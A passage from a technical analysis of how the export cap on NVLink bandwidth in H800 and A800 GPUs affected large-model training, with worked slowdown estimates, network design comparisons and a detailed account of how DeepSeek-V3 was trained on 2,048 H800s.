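The microbatch size b and sequence length s cancel out. One factor of the width h remains in the denominator because arithmetic grows with the square of h, while transfers grow in proportion to h. Doubling h therefore halves r. Without overlap, the exposed share f is r/(1 + r).

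The next table applies this to eight GPUs per layer at 60% of peak. Models with seven or eight billion parameters typically have a width of 4,096. Li and colleagues used a width of 8,192 for a 39-billion-parameter model, and Narayanan and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model with a width of 25,600.

| Width | H800 step longer than H100 by | A800 step longer than A100 by |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 42% | 10% |
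| 8,192 | 25% | 5% |
| 12,288 | 18% | 4% |
| 25,600 | 9% | 2% |

In this respect, the cap had the least effect on the largest dense models, although it was aimed at the biggest training runs.

The losses at the top of the table are also the easiest to avoid. A small model does not need eight GPUs per layer, and r shrinks with t − 1. Splitting the GPT-3 layer among four GPUs instead of eight reduces the H800's loss from 18% to 8%, and splitting it between two reduces the loss to 3%. The developer then has to get the memory another way, usually by adding pipeline stages, which increases idle time. Li and colleagues' faster result with four GPUs per layer fits this pattern.

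A training step also includes pipeline idle time and transfers between nodes. The idle time is a multiple of the time one stage needs for a microbatch, so if the slower NVLink makes each stage take 18% longer, the idle time also grows by about 18%. Transfers between nodes take as long on an H800 as on an H100, which reduces the overall slowdown. If they take up 10% of the H100's step, the whole step takes 16% longer instead of 18%.

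### Overlapping transfers with arithmetic

If the arithmetic and transfers overlap perfectly, a layer takes as long as the slower of the two. In the GPT-3 example, the H800 takes 4.7 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 1.8 for the transfers, so the cap would add no time.

A GPU can stay busy at peak speed only if it does enough operations for each byte it sends or receives. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) puts this threshold at 484 operations per byte for an A100's NVLink. Dividing peak speed by NVLink bandwidth gives a threshold of about 2,500 for an H800, and the GPT-3 layer does about 4,000. Narrower layers do fewer operations per byte. At 60% of peak speed with eight GPUs per layer, transfers on an H800 take longer than the arithmetic when the layer width is below about 4,600, so no schedule can overlap all of them with computation.

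To overlap a tensor-parallel transfer, the GPU needs other work that does not depend on the sum it is waiting for.

In the backward pass, a GPU can compute the gradients of a block's parameters while the all-reduce for the gradient of the block's input is under way. In *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) assume that this overlap hides both backward all-reduces under the usual pipeline schedule, so only the two forward ones add time to the step. On that assumption, the H800's loss on the GPT-3 layer falls from 18% to 10%, and the A800's from 4% to 2%. Li and colleagues instead assume that tensor-parallel transfers typically cannot overlap with computation. Which assumption is more accurate for a given run depends on its software and settings.

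The forward pass needs a more complex schedule. Qi and colleagues interleave the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so that each computes while the other communicates. With p pipeline stages and m microbatches, the GPU waits for 2m rounds of transfers per step under the usual schedule and 2p + 1 under theirs. With four stages and 64 microbatches, that is nine rounds instead of 128, but peak activation memory rises from 10 units to 12.

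One paper tested a schedule that hides the backward pass's transfers behind computation. On up to 32 A800s, it raised language-model throughput by up to 12% over existing schedules. Some of the gain came from shorter pipeline idle time, so it doesn't isolate the delay caused by NVLink. The paper also found that tensor-parallel waiting took 27.5% of a layer's forward pass with eight GPUs sharing the layer and sequences of 6,144 tokens. If the cap had made all of that waiting 50% longer, the forward pass would have taken about 10% longer than on an A100. The whole layer would have taken only about 4% longer, because the backward pass does about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and its transfers are hidden.

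Not every improvement to the pipeline helps when NVLink is slower. Qi and colleagues calculate that a schedule called ZB-V, which splits the backward pass into two parts to fill idle time in the pipeline, exposes all four all-reduces, so it is more worthwhile on an H100 than on an H800.

Domino cuts each microbatch into smaller, independent pieces along the batch dimension, so the GPU can compute one piece while the all-reduce for the previous piece is running. On H100 servers, this made training up to 1.3 times as fast as with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software. Domino also includes compiler optimizations, which may account for part of the speedup.

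A third approach splits individual matrix multiplications and starts sending the first results before the last are ready. *T-CCL* (2026) reports tests of it on GH200s, Nvidia modules that combine a Hopper GPU with a CPU. Overlapping computation with communication helped overall, but with four GPUs per layer, some of the smaller multiplications ran slower than without overlap because they involved too little computation to cover the transfer time.

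More overlap does not always make a training step faster. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to train a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on A100s. The one that overlapped more of its communication was slower. It spread the experts over fewer GPUs, so each expert had more copies to synchronize, and the extra traffic took more time than the overlap saved.

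Overlapping transfers with computation also matters on uncapped hardware. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) modelled a 1.8-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a future cluster with 64-GPU nodes, and found that training was up to 15% slower without overlap in tensor and data parallelism. Developers who faced no export cap therefore also had reasons to write software that overlaps transfers, and Chinese developers could use whatever they published.

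### Simulated training steps

A calculation for one layer leaves out most of what happens in a large cluster. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the rail-only network, modeled the whole training step. Their model adds up the time for arithmetic and for tensor, pipeline and data parallelism along the critical path, the chain of operations that determines when the step ends.

Wang and colleagues checked their method by predicting the results of Korthikanti and colleagues' training runs on between one and 280 servers of eight A100s. They compared predicted and measured hardware FLOPs utilization, which resembles MFU but counts all the arithmetic the chips do, including recomputation. The prediction was off by 1.8% for the trillion-parameter model. The error grew as the models got smaller, reaching 10.8% for the 22-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to idealized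 assumptions about computation, communication and overlap, and to an underestimate of memory overhead.

They then varied link speeds for the trillion-parameter model. In nodes of eight GPUs, raising the in-node bandwidth from 300 to 1,200 GB/s each way cut the step time by 8.0% on average. Raising the network bandwidth from 100 to 400 Gb/s per GPU improved it by 35.9%. Quadrupling the in-node bandwidth, which the rule capped, therefore helped such a cluster much less than quadrupling the uncapped network bandwidth.

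These simulations don't cover the H800, whose NVLink runs at 200 GB/s. The slowest in-node link they include is 300 GB/s, the speed of an A100's NVLink, but the formula can extend them to slower links. Making a link four times as fast removes three quarters of the time spent waiting for it, so a saving of 8.0% suggests that waiting took about 10.7% of the step at 300 GB/s. Scaling the waiting time to 200 GB/s for an H800 and 450 GB/s for an H100 makes the H800's step about 9% longer. The layer calculation for a model of this width also gives 9%. The agreement is partly luck, since the simulation includes network time and the layer calculation does not, but a real figure of 30% for a similar run would be surprising.

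The effect of network speed is also plausible compared with measurements. Cutting step time by 35.9% makes training about 1.6 times as fast. *TRANSIT* (2026) compared 400 and 100 Gb/s NICs on real but small clusters. The faster NICs raised throughput by a factor of 1.5 on 24 GPUs with FSDP, and by a factor of 2.4 on 16 GPUs that combined FSDP with tensor parallelism.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of GPUs in a node, this time on clusters of 16,384 to 65,536 H100s. For a model with 146 billion parameters, each step took 43.3% less time with eight GPUs per node than with one, where all communication between GPUs goes over the network instead of NVLink. Going from eight GPUs per node to 256 cut the time by another 30.6%. The trillion-parameter model gained less from larger nodes, and its step time levelled off above 32 GPUs per node. With 256, its step time was within 0.9% of that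 on a hypothetical cluster in which NVLink connected every GPU to every other, and the smaller model's was within 4.1%.

Having NVLink at all thus matters more than having it at full speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that tensor parallelism across eight GPUs is 10 to 30 times slower on servers that have only PCIe, and advises against splitting a layer across more than two GPUs on such servers. The 2022 rule slowed the H100's link by only a factor of 2.25, so Chinese buyers kept most of the benefit of an eight-GPU node.

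Larger batches reduce the penalty of small nodes. Wang and colleagues compared eight-GPU nodes with the hypothetical all-NVLink cluster for training the trillion-parameter model on 32,768 GPUs. The eight-GPU nodes reached 65% of the ideal performance with 256 sequences per step and 85% with 4,096. For 256-GPU nodes, the same increase in batch size raised performance from 95% to 99%. A bigger batch gives each GPU more arithmetic per step, while the gradients GPUs exchange at the end stay the same size. This mainly reduces the share of time lost on the network between nodes, because NVLink traffic grows with the batch.

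### Replaying recorded runs

Ding and colleagues avoided some of the idealization by recording real training steps on a supercomputer with four A100s per node, keeping the measured computation times, and simulating only the data transfers, at different link speeds.

Doubling the number of GPUs per node was the best upgrade for two smaller models, cutting step time by 53.9% and 46.7%. Two larger runs, on 128 and 256 GPUs, gained less than 4% because arithmetic took up most of each step. Ding and colleagues conclude that bigger nodes are a better investment than faster links inside them for medium and large training runs.

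The paper does not state the gain from a faster NVLink, but its comparison with Google's AI chips, called TPUs, limits it. In one training workload, doubling the speed of the TPU's links helped 22.8 times as much as doubling the speed of the A100's NVLink. Doubling a link's speed can save at most half of a step, so the A100 saved at most 2.2%. Under the slowdown formula, that saving is f/2 of the step, the same share that an A800 loses, so an A800 would have been at most about 2% slower on this workload.

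This is weak evidence about well-run clusters. The A100 runs of the smaller models had an average MFU of only 4.9%, mostly because the GPUs were waiting for the network between nodes. When a cluster already loses that much time elsewhere, a slower NVLink lengthens the training step by only a small percentage.

### Where simulations and real runs part ways

Wang and colleagues checked their model only on A100s. An H100 does arithmetic about three times as fast, so transfers take up more of the step and errors in modeling them matter more. The 10.8% error for the smallest model is also larger than the 8.0% effect of in-node bandwidth. Errors that affect the fast-link and slow-link simulations equally cancel out when the two are compared, but errors in the assumed overlap between transfers and computation do not, and that overlap determines whether a slow NVLink matters.

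Simulations also tend to assume that engineers have found a good configuration. Wang and colleagues' study of node size tried every way of dividing the model and kept the fastest. Real teams often use slower configurations. When Ding and colleagues tuned two common training programs for the same eight-billion-parameter model on the same 16 GPUs, one took 1.50 seconds per step and the other 0.44. Li and colleagues changed only the microbatch size on GPUs that appear to be H800s and raised throughput by 11% to 36% over the setting that Megatron-LM's developers recommend.

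Differences of this size are at least as large as most estimates of the cap's effect. A skilled team on H800s could therefore outperform a careless one on H100s, and a comparison of two clusters run by different teams is weak evidence about the effect of NVLink unless their software is similar.

The simulated bandwidth results are for a dense model, and neither the 8.0% nor the 9% figure carries over to a mixture-of-experts model, which has a different traffic pattern.

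## What InfiniBand between servers could and could not make up

The cap cut NVLink bandwidth on H100-generation GPUs from 450 GB/s in each direction to 200, a loss of 250 GB/s. A 400 Gb/s NIC carries 50 GB/s each way, so replacing the lost bandwidth would have taken five extra NICs per GPU, or 40 per eight-GPU node. Each GPU's PCIe connection could not have carried that traffic, because it moves about 64 GB/s each way and the GPU's existing NIC already uses 50 of that.

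Nvidia also could not have made up for the cut by building a faster connection out of the chip. The rule allowed the H800 less than 72 GB/s of additional bandwidth, counting both directions, and the cut had removed 500 GB/s by the same measure.

Zhao and colleagues write that each of DeepSeek's nodes has eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand NICs "to compensate" for the slower NVLink. Together these carry 400 GB/s each way, while the NVLink cut removed 2,000 GB/s each way across the node's eight GPUs. The NICs were also standard equipment. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) lists the same eight 400 Gb/s connections for each of the 55 DGX H800s, Nvidia's own H800 servers, in its cluster. The eight-GPU H100 nodes in *TRANSIT* have them too, alongside full-speed NVLink. A standard H800 cluster therefore had the same network as a standard H100 cluster, so the network did not offset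 the slower NVLink.

DeepSeek's statement makes more sense as a reason not to economize on the network. A developer who wanted to rely less on NVLink needed a server with plenty of network bandwidth, and servers varied widely in how much they had. Tencent Cloud's *Instance Specifications* lists one A800 server with 1.6 Tb/s for its eight GPUs and another with 800 Gb/s, which is 25 or 12.5 GB/s each way per GPU. An older A100 server has full-speed NVLink but only 100 Gb/s of network bandwidth for all eight GPUs, or about 1.6 GB/s each.

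### Moving work onto the network

The rule did not slow InfiniBand, so pipeline, data-parallel and expert traffic between nodes moves as fast in an H800 cluster as in an H100 cluster. Zhao and colleagues measured expert traffic on 16 to 128 GPUs, with 4,096 tokens on each, and found that every GPU exchanged more than 40 GB/s, close to the NIC's limit of 50 GB/s.

A developer can reduce the effect of the cap by dividing the model so that less data goes over NVLink and more goes through the NICs. An H800's NVLink is four times as fast as its NIC, so this saves transfer time only if it removes more than four bytes of NVLink traffic for every byte it adds to the network. On an H100, it would have to remove more than nine.

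Replacing some tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism passes this test easily. For example, GPT-3 could be trained on 64 GPUs with 64 microbatches of one sequence each per step. In one layout, eight GPUs share each layer and the pipeline has eight stages. In the other, four GPUs share each layer and there are 16 stages. For each sequence, the second layout cuts a GPU's NVLink traffic from 4.2 GB to 1.8 GB and raises its NIC traffic from 13 MB to 25 MB if all pipeline transfers cross the network.

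The drawback is that idle time rises from 11% to 23% of useful time. The table gives the average time per sequence, including idle time, under the earlier assumptions that GPUs compute at 60% of peak, links run at rated speed and nothing overlaps.

| Layout | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs per layer, 8 stages | 73 ms | 86 ms |
| Four GPUs per layer, 16 stages | 75 ms | 81 ms |

The H100 is faster with eight GPUs per layer and the H800 with four. A developer who kept the eight-GPU layout on H800s would lose 18%, and switching to four would reduce the loss to 11%. The switch helps only because the step has many microbatches. With 32 instead of 64, the extra idle time exceeds the time the switch saves. Schedules that fill the idle time would make the switch more attractive.

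*RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a 70-billion-parameter model on 96 A100s with one faulty, slowed link in the part of the network that carried tensor-parallel traffic. Removing 25% of the link's bandwidth lengthened training by at most 1.8% on average in any of six layouts. Removing 75% lengthened it by up to 34.8%. The best layout on healthy links had eight GPUs per layer and no pipeline. After the 75% cut, it was typically 4.9% slower than a layout with three GPUs per layer and four pipeline stages. The cap removed 56% of NVLink's bandwidth, which is between the two cases. The simulated links formed a grid instead of meeting at a switch, so the percentages do not carry over to an H800 node, but the shift toward pipeline parallelism probably does.

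### Messages forwarded through a neighbouring GPU

Some traffic between nodes also uses NVLink, and the cap slows that part of the transfer. In many clusters, each rail has its own switch. In Nvidia's example, a message taking the direct route from GPU 0 in one node to GPU 3 in another passes through the switch for GPU 0's rail, a second-tier switch that connects the rails, and the switch for GPU 3's rail. Other traffic can delay it along the way.

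In 2022, Nvidia added a shortcut called PXN (PCI × NVLink) to its communication library. To send a message to GPU 3 in another node, GPU 0 writes it over NVLink into the memory of GPU 3 in its own node. That GPU's NIC then sends it to the other node through a single switch. The library can also combine up to eight messages for the same destination into one. In Nvidia's tests, PXN made all-to-all exchanges more than twice as fast.

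Wang and colleagues calculated the cost of this detour for their rail-only network, which has no second-tier switches, so that GPUs must forward all traffic between rails. Suppose that there are x GPUs in each of y nodes and that every pair of GPUs exchanges D bytes. C_F is again the speed of NVLink and C_S the speed of the NIC. The network phase takes x(y − 1)D/C_S, the NVLink phase adds y(x − 1)D/C_F, and the overhead is the ratio of the two:

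overhead = [y(x − 1) / (x(y − 1))] × C_S/C_F

With eight nodes of eight GPUs, the first factor is 1, so the overheads are the ones given earlier, 11% for the H100 and 25% for the H800. With two nodes, the first factor is 1.75 and the H800's overhead is 44%. With a very large number of nodes, the H800's overhead falls to about 22%.

Forwarding also slows an H100 cluster, so the cap accounts for only part of the 25%. With eight nodes, a forwarded all-to-all takes 1.25 times the network time on an H800 and 1.11 times on an H100, so the exchange takes 12.5% longer on the H800. If an H100 spends 20% of its step waiting for these exchanges, the H800's step is 2.5% longer. Even at 60%, Nvidia's upper estimate for unoptimized exchanges in a model like DeepSeek-V3, it would be 7.5% longer.

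These are upper estimates, because GPUs can forward each piece of data while the next one is arriving. An H800's NVLink is four times as fast as the NIC, so forwarding this way adds almost no time.

Forwarding software can limit speed more than the link does, on capped and uncapped chips alike. In *SwiftEP* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues, mostly from Tencent, tested DeepSeek's open-source library for expert traffic on 16 and 32 H20s, later Nvidia chips for China with full-speed NVLink. The links should have allowed about 94 GB/s per GPU with 16 GPUs and 65 with 32, but the library fell well short of both. When the team replaced the real NVLink transfers with a pause as long as a perfect transfer would take, the speed rose almost to the limit. The bottleneck was the way the library copied data, which used up the registers on the GPU's cores.

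The copying also occupies cores that could be training the model. Zhao and colleagues set aside up to 20 of the H800's cores (streaming multiprocessors) for communication. Nvidia says its newer Hybrid-EP library gets close to the NIC's maximum speed with about four cores, and raises throughput on DeepSeek-V3 by 14% compared with DeepSeek's library. That gain is nearly twice the largest penalty the formula attributes to the cap, so better software could matter more than a faster NVLink for this kind of traffic.

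### DeepSeek's eight-plane network

DeepSeek went further and built a network that relies on forwarding. Large clusters often use a fat tree, in which layers of switches have enough links between them for every GPU to send at full speed. Each switch in the bottom layer uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the layer above. With 64-port InfiniBand switches, two layers can connect 64 × 64 / 2 = 2,048 GPUs. A bigger cluster needs a third layer, which adds cost and delay.

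The engineers avoided the third layer by building eight separate two-layer trees, called planes. The first GPU of every node and its NIC belong to the first plane, the second GPU and its NIC to the second, and so on. Each plane can serve 2,048 nodes, so the whole network can connect 16,384 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues estimate the network costs about $4,390 per GPU, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer fat tree. Congestion in one plane cannot spread to the others.

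No switch connects the planes. When the first GPU in one node has data for the second GPU in another, the data must change planes inside a node, over NVLink or PCIe. DeepSeek's network lacks the upper switches that would let an ordinary network carry this traffic when forwarding inside a node is slow. DeepSeek therefore chose a design that puts more demand on the link the US government had capped.

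To test the design, the engineers rewired their cluster and trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs with each network. The cluster processed 272.80 billion tokens a day with the eight-plane network, at 19.93 seconds per training step, and 272.52 billion with a standard network that connected all the rails, at 19.95 seconds per step. Zhao and colleagues attribute the 0.1% difference to normal fluctuation and measurement error. All-to-all exchanges on 32 to 128 GPUs were also about equally fast on both networks.

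The test shows that splitting the network into planes did not hurt performance at this size. Because the standard network also used PXN, only a comparison with H100s could show whether forwarding over a capped NVLink reduces performance.

DeepSeek also gained little from the lower cost of the design, because an ordinary two-layer tree can already connect 2,048 GPUs. The savings begin with larger clusters, which DeepSeek says policy and regulation kept it from building.

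### Tencent's Ethernet clusters

Tencent, one of China's largest cloud providers, announced an H800 cluster on 14 April 2023, less than a month after the chip's launch. *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push* (Lv, 2023) gives the bandwidth between servers as 3.2 terabytes. Tencent Cloud lists 3.2 terabits per second, an eighth as much, which matches the combined bandwidth of eight 400 Gb/s NICs. Tencent's H800 nodes had as much network bandwidth as DeepSeek's.

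Instead of InfiniBand, Tencent used RoCE, which lets one server write directly into another's memory over Ethernet. According to Zhao and colleagues, RoCE is considerably cheaper, and its switches typically have 128 ports instead of 64, which makes large clusters easier to build. Very small messages take 5.6 microseconds to cross two layers of switches on RoCE and 3.7 on InfiniBand. This difference hardly matters for a pipeline transfer that lasts a millisecond, but it can matter for the small exchanges between a model's experts when it is answering users.

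RoCE's usual routing is a bigger problem for training. It assigns each stream of data to one path. Training produces a few large, regular streams, so several can end up on the same link while other links are idle. Zhao and colleagues recommend adaptive routing, which spreads the packets over many paths.

Tencent claimed that its Xingmai network could connect up to 100,000 GPUs, raise GPU utilization by 40% and cut training costs by 30% to 60% (TechNode, *Tencent Cloud unveils high performance computing network*, 2023). Deng (2024) reported in *Tencent boosts AI training efficiency without Nvidia's most advanced chips* that a second version made network communication 60% more efficient and language model training 20% more efficient. These figures are hard to compare with other results without a description of the tests.

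If the 2024 figures are right, and communication became 1.6 times as fast and training 1.2 times as fast, GPUs must previously have spent about 44% of each step waiting for the network. A cluster like that loses far more time to its network than to a capped NVLink, so the figures probably describe a favourable case.

If gains of this size are real, an H800 cluster with a well-tuned network could outperform an H100 cluster with a poor one. But H100 owners can tune their networks too, so tuning does not remove the H800's disadvantage when the teams are equally skilled.

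### When the network becomes the limit

Moving traffic off NVLink helps only while the network has spare capacity. To find where that capacity runs out, Karfakis and colleagues simulated training Llama 3.1 405B, a dense Meta model, on 128 to 4,096 A100s. They tried 1,121 combinations of layout and network, with a fixed batch of 64 long sequences. The two networks gave each GPU either 25 GB/s, which is usual for A100s, or 50 GB/s.

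In simulation, the two networks performed equally well up to 2,048 GPUs. At 4,096, the best layout on the slower network took 1.64 times as long as the best on the faster one. Because the batch did not grow with the cluster, each GPU did less computation relative to the gradient data it exchanged. Layouts with many data-parallel copies and few pipeline stages slowed down first. The simulator's predictions for dense models on A100s were off by 9.9% on average, far less than the 64% gap between the networks at 4,096 GPUs.

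An H800 or H100 would probably reach this limit on a smaller cluster. An A100 on the slower network can receive 0.08 bytes from other nodes for every thousand operations it performs at peak speed. An H800 or H100 with a 400 Gb/s NIC can receive only 0.05, because Nvidia tripled the arithmetic speed between generations but only doubled the speed of the usual NIC. The cap does not contribute to this problem, which H100 clusters also have.

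Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, found that how much network bandwidth limits training depends heavily on the run. They recorded real training steps and calculated how long they would take on faster or slower networks, keeping computation times and NVLink speed fixed. For Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, going from 100 to 200 Gb/s per GPU roughly halved the step time, and the gains became small only above 800 Gb/s. At 20 Gb/s, a step would take almost 30 times as long as at the cluster's actual 200 Gb/s. Such a run could still gain from a network faster than the H800's 400 Gb/s, although a faster or slower GPU would shift these thresholds.

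The other modeled training run was for Grok-1, xAI's mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, on 4,096 GPUs. Its step time hardly changed with bandwidth, because computation took up most of the step. This is surprising for a model with so much all-to-all traffic on so many GPUs. But the two runs also used different chips and network speeds, so the contrast does not show that mixture-of-experts models need less bandwidth. The calculations also leave out congestion, so a busy network could limit training even where they show no limit.

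*TRANSIT* reports measurements rather than calculations, though on no more than 64 GPUs. Its researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model on 16 nodes of four H100s. When they slowed one node's NICs from 400 to 100 Gb/s, the throughput of the whole job fell by half because the other 15 nodes had to wait for the slow one in every exchange. A cluster's slowest connection therefore limits the whole network, and a developer who moves more traffic onto the network depends more on every NIC working properly.

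Using fewer GPUs made training less sensitive to the network. *TRANSIT* uses fewer by keeping part of the training data in the server's CPU memory. With tensor parallelism and FSDP, 100 Gb/s NICs slowed training by a factor of 2.4 on 16 GPUs and 1.5 on eight. At that bandwidth, each of the eight GPUs did 44% more useful work than each of the 16. The smaller job still takes longer overall, so this approach suits a team short of bandwidth or chips better than one that needs to finish quickly.

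These tests also give a rough idea of what a cap on the network would have done. Slowing the NICs to a quarter of their speed cut throughput by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4, while the H800's estimated loss on a dense model the size of GPT-3 or larger was 9% to 18%. The comparison is uneven, because the cap left NVLink at 44% of its speed rather than 25%, and the tests used at most 24 GPUs. But the 35.9% gain from faster NICs in Wang and colleagues' simulation also suggests that the network mattered more than NVLink.

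## How DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, has published the most detailed account of a large training run on capped chips. Its model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 256 nodes of eight H800s each.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for the whole run. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million of them, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

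The pre-training figure looks calculated rather than measured. It is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports per trillion tokens, and it equals 54.2 days on 2,048 GPUs. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured on the same cluster, the run would also take about 54 days, not counting repairs or restarts. The real run may therefore have taken somewhat longer, but the speed is consistent across DeepSeek's two papers.

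### Sixteen stages and groups of 64 GPUs

DeepSeek combined three ways of dividing the work. Pipeline parallelism split the model's 61 layers into 16 stages of about four layers each. Within each stage, expert parallelism spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight nodes. That takes 16 × 64 = 1,024 GPUs, so the cluster could hold two copies of the model, which data parallelism with ZeRO-1 kept synchronized.

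The first three layers have ordinary feed-forward blocks. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts, from which the router picks eight for each token. With 64 GPUs sharing a layer, each GPU holds four of the 256 routed experts.

### How the model fitted without tensor parallelism

DeepSeek-V3 relied mainly on expert parallelism to spread each layer's memory over several GPUs. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The experts in all 58 layers total about 654 billion parameters, which is 97% of the model. Each GPU needed a full copy only of its stage's share of the other 17 billion, which are mostly in the attention blocks.

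By this count, each GPU holds about 0.6 billion expert parameters and 1.1 billion others for its stage. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule doubles the total to about 3.4 billion, because it gives every GPU a second group of layers. At two bytes per weight and four per gradient, the weights and gradients take up about 20 GB of the H800's 80 GB. DeepSeek stored the optimizer's two running averages in a 16-bit format instead of the usual 32-bit. If ZeRO-1 divides the optimizer's data evenly, that data adds less than 3 GB per GPU.

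Much of the remaining memory goes to activations, which a GPU computes in the forward pass and needs again in the backward pass. DeepSeek stored many of them in FP8, an 8-bit number format that takes half the space of BF16. It recomputed the results of normalization steps and some attention projections instead of storing them, because this takes little computation. DeepSeek also tracked a running average of the model's parameters to judge the model's quality, and kept that average in CPU memory.

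These savings left enough room for each GPU to process whole attention blocks by itself, so the run had none of the all-reduces that make a dense model dependent on NVLink.

### DualPipe

Spreading the experts over eight nodes causes heavy traffic between nodes. DeepSeek puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1. A GPU that waited for each transfer to finish before computing again would be idle about half the time.

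DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe to fill that time with other work. It divides each GPU's work into chunks, each covering one microbatch in one direction, forward or backward. A chunk consists of attention, the dispatch, the experts' computation and the combine.

In a backward chunk, DualPipe also splits each of the two computing parts. It computes the gradients for a block's input first because the layer before it needs them, and it can compute the gradients for the weights later because no other stage needs them.

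DualPipe runs a forward chunk of one microbatch alongside a backward chunk of another. While one computes, the other sends and receives data, and then they switch. The engineers manually adjusted the split of GPU cores between communication and computation.

This only works if each GPU always has a forward chunk and a backward chunk that do not depend on each other. DualPipe ensures this by feeding microbatches into the pipeline from both ends at once, so each GPU needs two groups of layers, one for each stream. The GPUs at one end, for example, run the first stage for microbatches that enter there and the last stage for those that entered at the other end. In the middle of a training step, every GPU has a forward chunk from one stream to pair with a backward chunk from the other.

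The two streams also reduce the pipeline's idle time, because the far end no longer has to wait for the first microbatch to cross the whole pipeline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares DualPipe with two other schedules. In the common one, 1F1B, each GPU alternates between one forward and one backward pass. ZB1P also postpones the weight gradients so that they fill idle moments. With p stages, the idle time per step is:

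1F1B: (p − 1) × (F + B)

ZB1P: (p − 1) × (F + B − 2W)

DualPipe: (p/2 − 1) × (F&B + B − 3W)

F is the time for a forward chunk, B for a whole backward chunk, W for the weight-gradient part of a backward chunk, and F&B for a forward and a backward chunk that overlap.

The table shows the formulas' results for 16 stages. Idle time is in units of one forward chunk's computing time, and the backward pass is assumed to take two units, one of them for weight gradients. In the last column, transfer time equals computing time and is split evenly between the two directions, and DualPipe overlaps all transfers with computation within each pair.

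| Schedule | Copies of the parameters | Peak activation memory | Idle time without expert traffic | Idle time at a 1:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | 1 | 16 | 45 | 90 |
| ZB1P | 1 | 16 | 15 | 60 |
| DualPipe | 2 | 17 | 14 | 24.5 |

DeepSeek writes that DualPipe is more efficient even without a heavy communication burden. Under these assumptions, it does beat 1F1B, but its advantage over ZB1P is tiny. DualPipe is much better than both when there is a lot of communication to overlap with computation, as there was in this run.

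DeepSeek did not publish a comparison of the same run with and without DualPipe. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, a trade-press analysis from January 2025, gave a hypothetical example in which GPUs wait 75% of the time. Perfect overlap would then make 2,048 of them work like 8,192. DeepSeek's 1:1 ratio of computation to communication implies at most a twofold gain.

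### What "fully hidden" means

DeepSeek writes that DualPipe can fully overlap both the all-to-all and the pipeline transfers with computation, so the GPU never waits for them. This is possible only while the transfers take no longer than the computation alongside them. A 1:1 ratio of computation to communication leaves no margin, so DeepSeek also had to reduce the traffic.

The claim applies to pairs of chunks, and a GPU does not always have a pair to work on during a step. In a 19.93-second step that Zhao and colleagues break down, overlapped pairs took 13.95 seconds, or 70%. Forward and backward work outside these pairs, done while the pipeline fills and empties, took another 3.6 seconds. Idle time took 2.06 seconds, about a tenth of the step, and the optimizer took 0.29 seconds. For the run as a whole, DeepSeek more cautiously describes the overlap as "near-full".

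Overlapping communication with computation can also slow the computation, because the two compete for the GPU's cores, caches and memory bandwidth. DeepSeek's engineers tuned the size of each transfer to keep it from taking up too much of the cache. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit lab, had less success on newer Nvidia B300 GPUs, where they tried two overlap schemes and adopted neither. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) report that overlap can lengthen the computation by more than the communication time it hides.

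### Node-limited routing

DeepSeek divided the 256 experts of each layer into eight groups of 32 and put each group on its own node. If the router picked eight experts at random, a given node would hold none of them with a probability of about 0.34:

C(224, 8) / C(256, 8) ≈ 0.34

The average token would therefore need experts on 8 × (1 − 0.34) ≈ 5.3 nodes, and fewer than one token in five would need four or fewer.

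Node-limited routing sends each token to experts on at most four nodes. For each token, the router scores all the experts and adds up the two highest scores on each node. It keeps the four nodes with the highest sums and chooses the eight experts from those nodes. This changes the model itself, because it can exclude an expert on another node that scored higher than one of the eight chosen. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek tested how such techniques affected accuracy in small models before the full run.

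The number of nodes matters because DeepSeek's software sends each token over InfiniBand only once per node. A GPU in the same rail receives the token's vector and forwards it over NVLink to every GPU in its node that holds a chosen expert. On the way back, each node adds up its results and sends them over the network as a single vector.

NVLink is fast enough for this even with the cap. DeepSeek got 160 GB/s out of the H800's NVLink, 3.2 times the NIC's rated 50 GB/s, so a GPU can forward 3.2 copies of a vector over NVLink in the time one vector arrives over InfiniBand. Eight experts spread over four nodes need only two copies per node on average. DeepSeek calculates that it could have used up to 13 experts per token (4 × 3.2 ≈ 13) without adding communication overhead.

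DeepSeek also converted the dispatched vectors to FP8, which halved their size compared with BF16. The results come back in BF16 because they need more precision, so total traffic falls by a quarter. Zhao and colleagues designed another format that spaces numbers on a logarithmic scale. With ten bits per number, it matched BF16 for the returning results in tests on small models. They didn't use it in the full training run because converting the numbers could add 50% to 100% to the overhead of the exchange.

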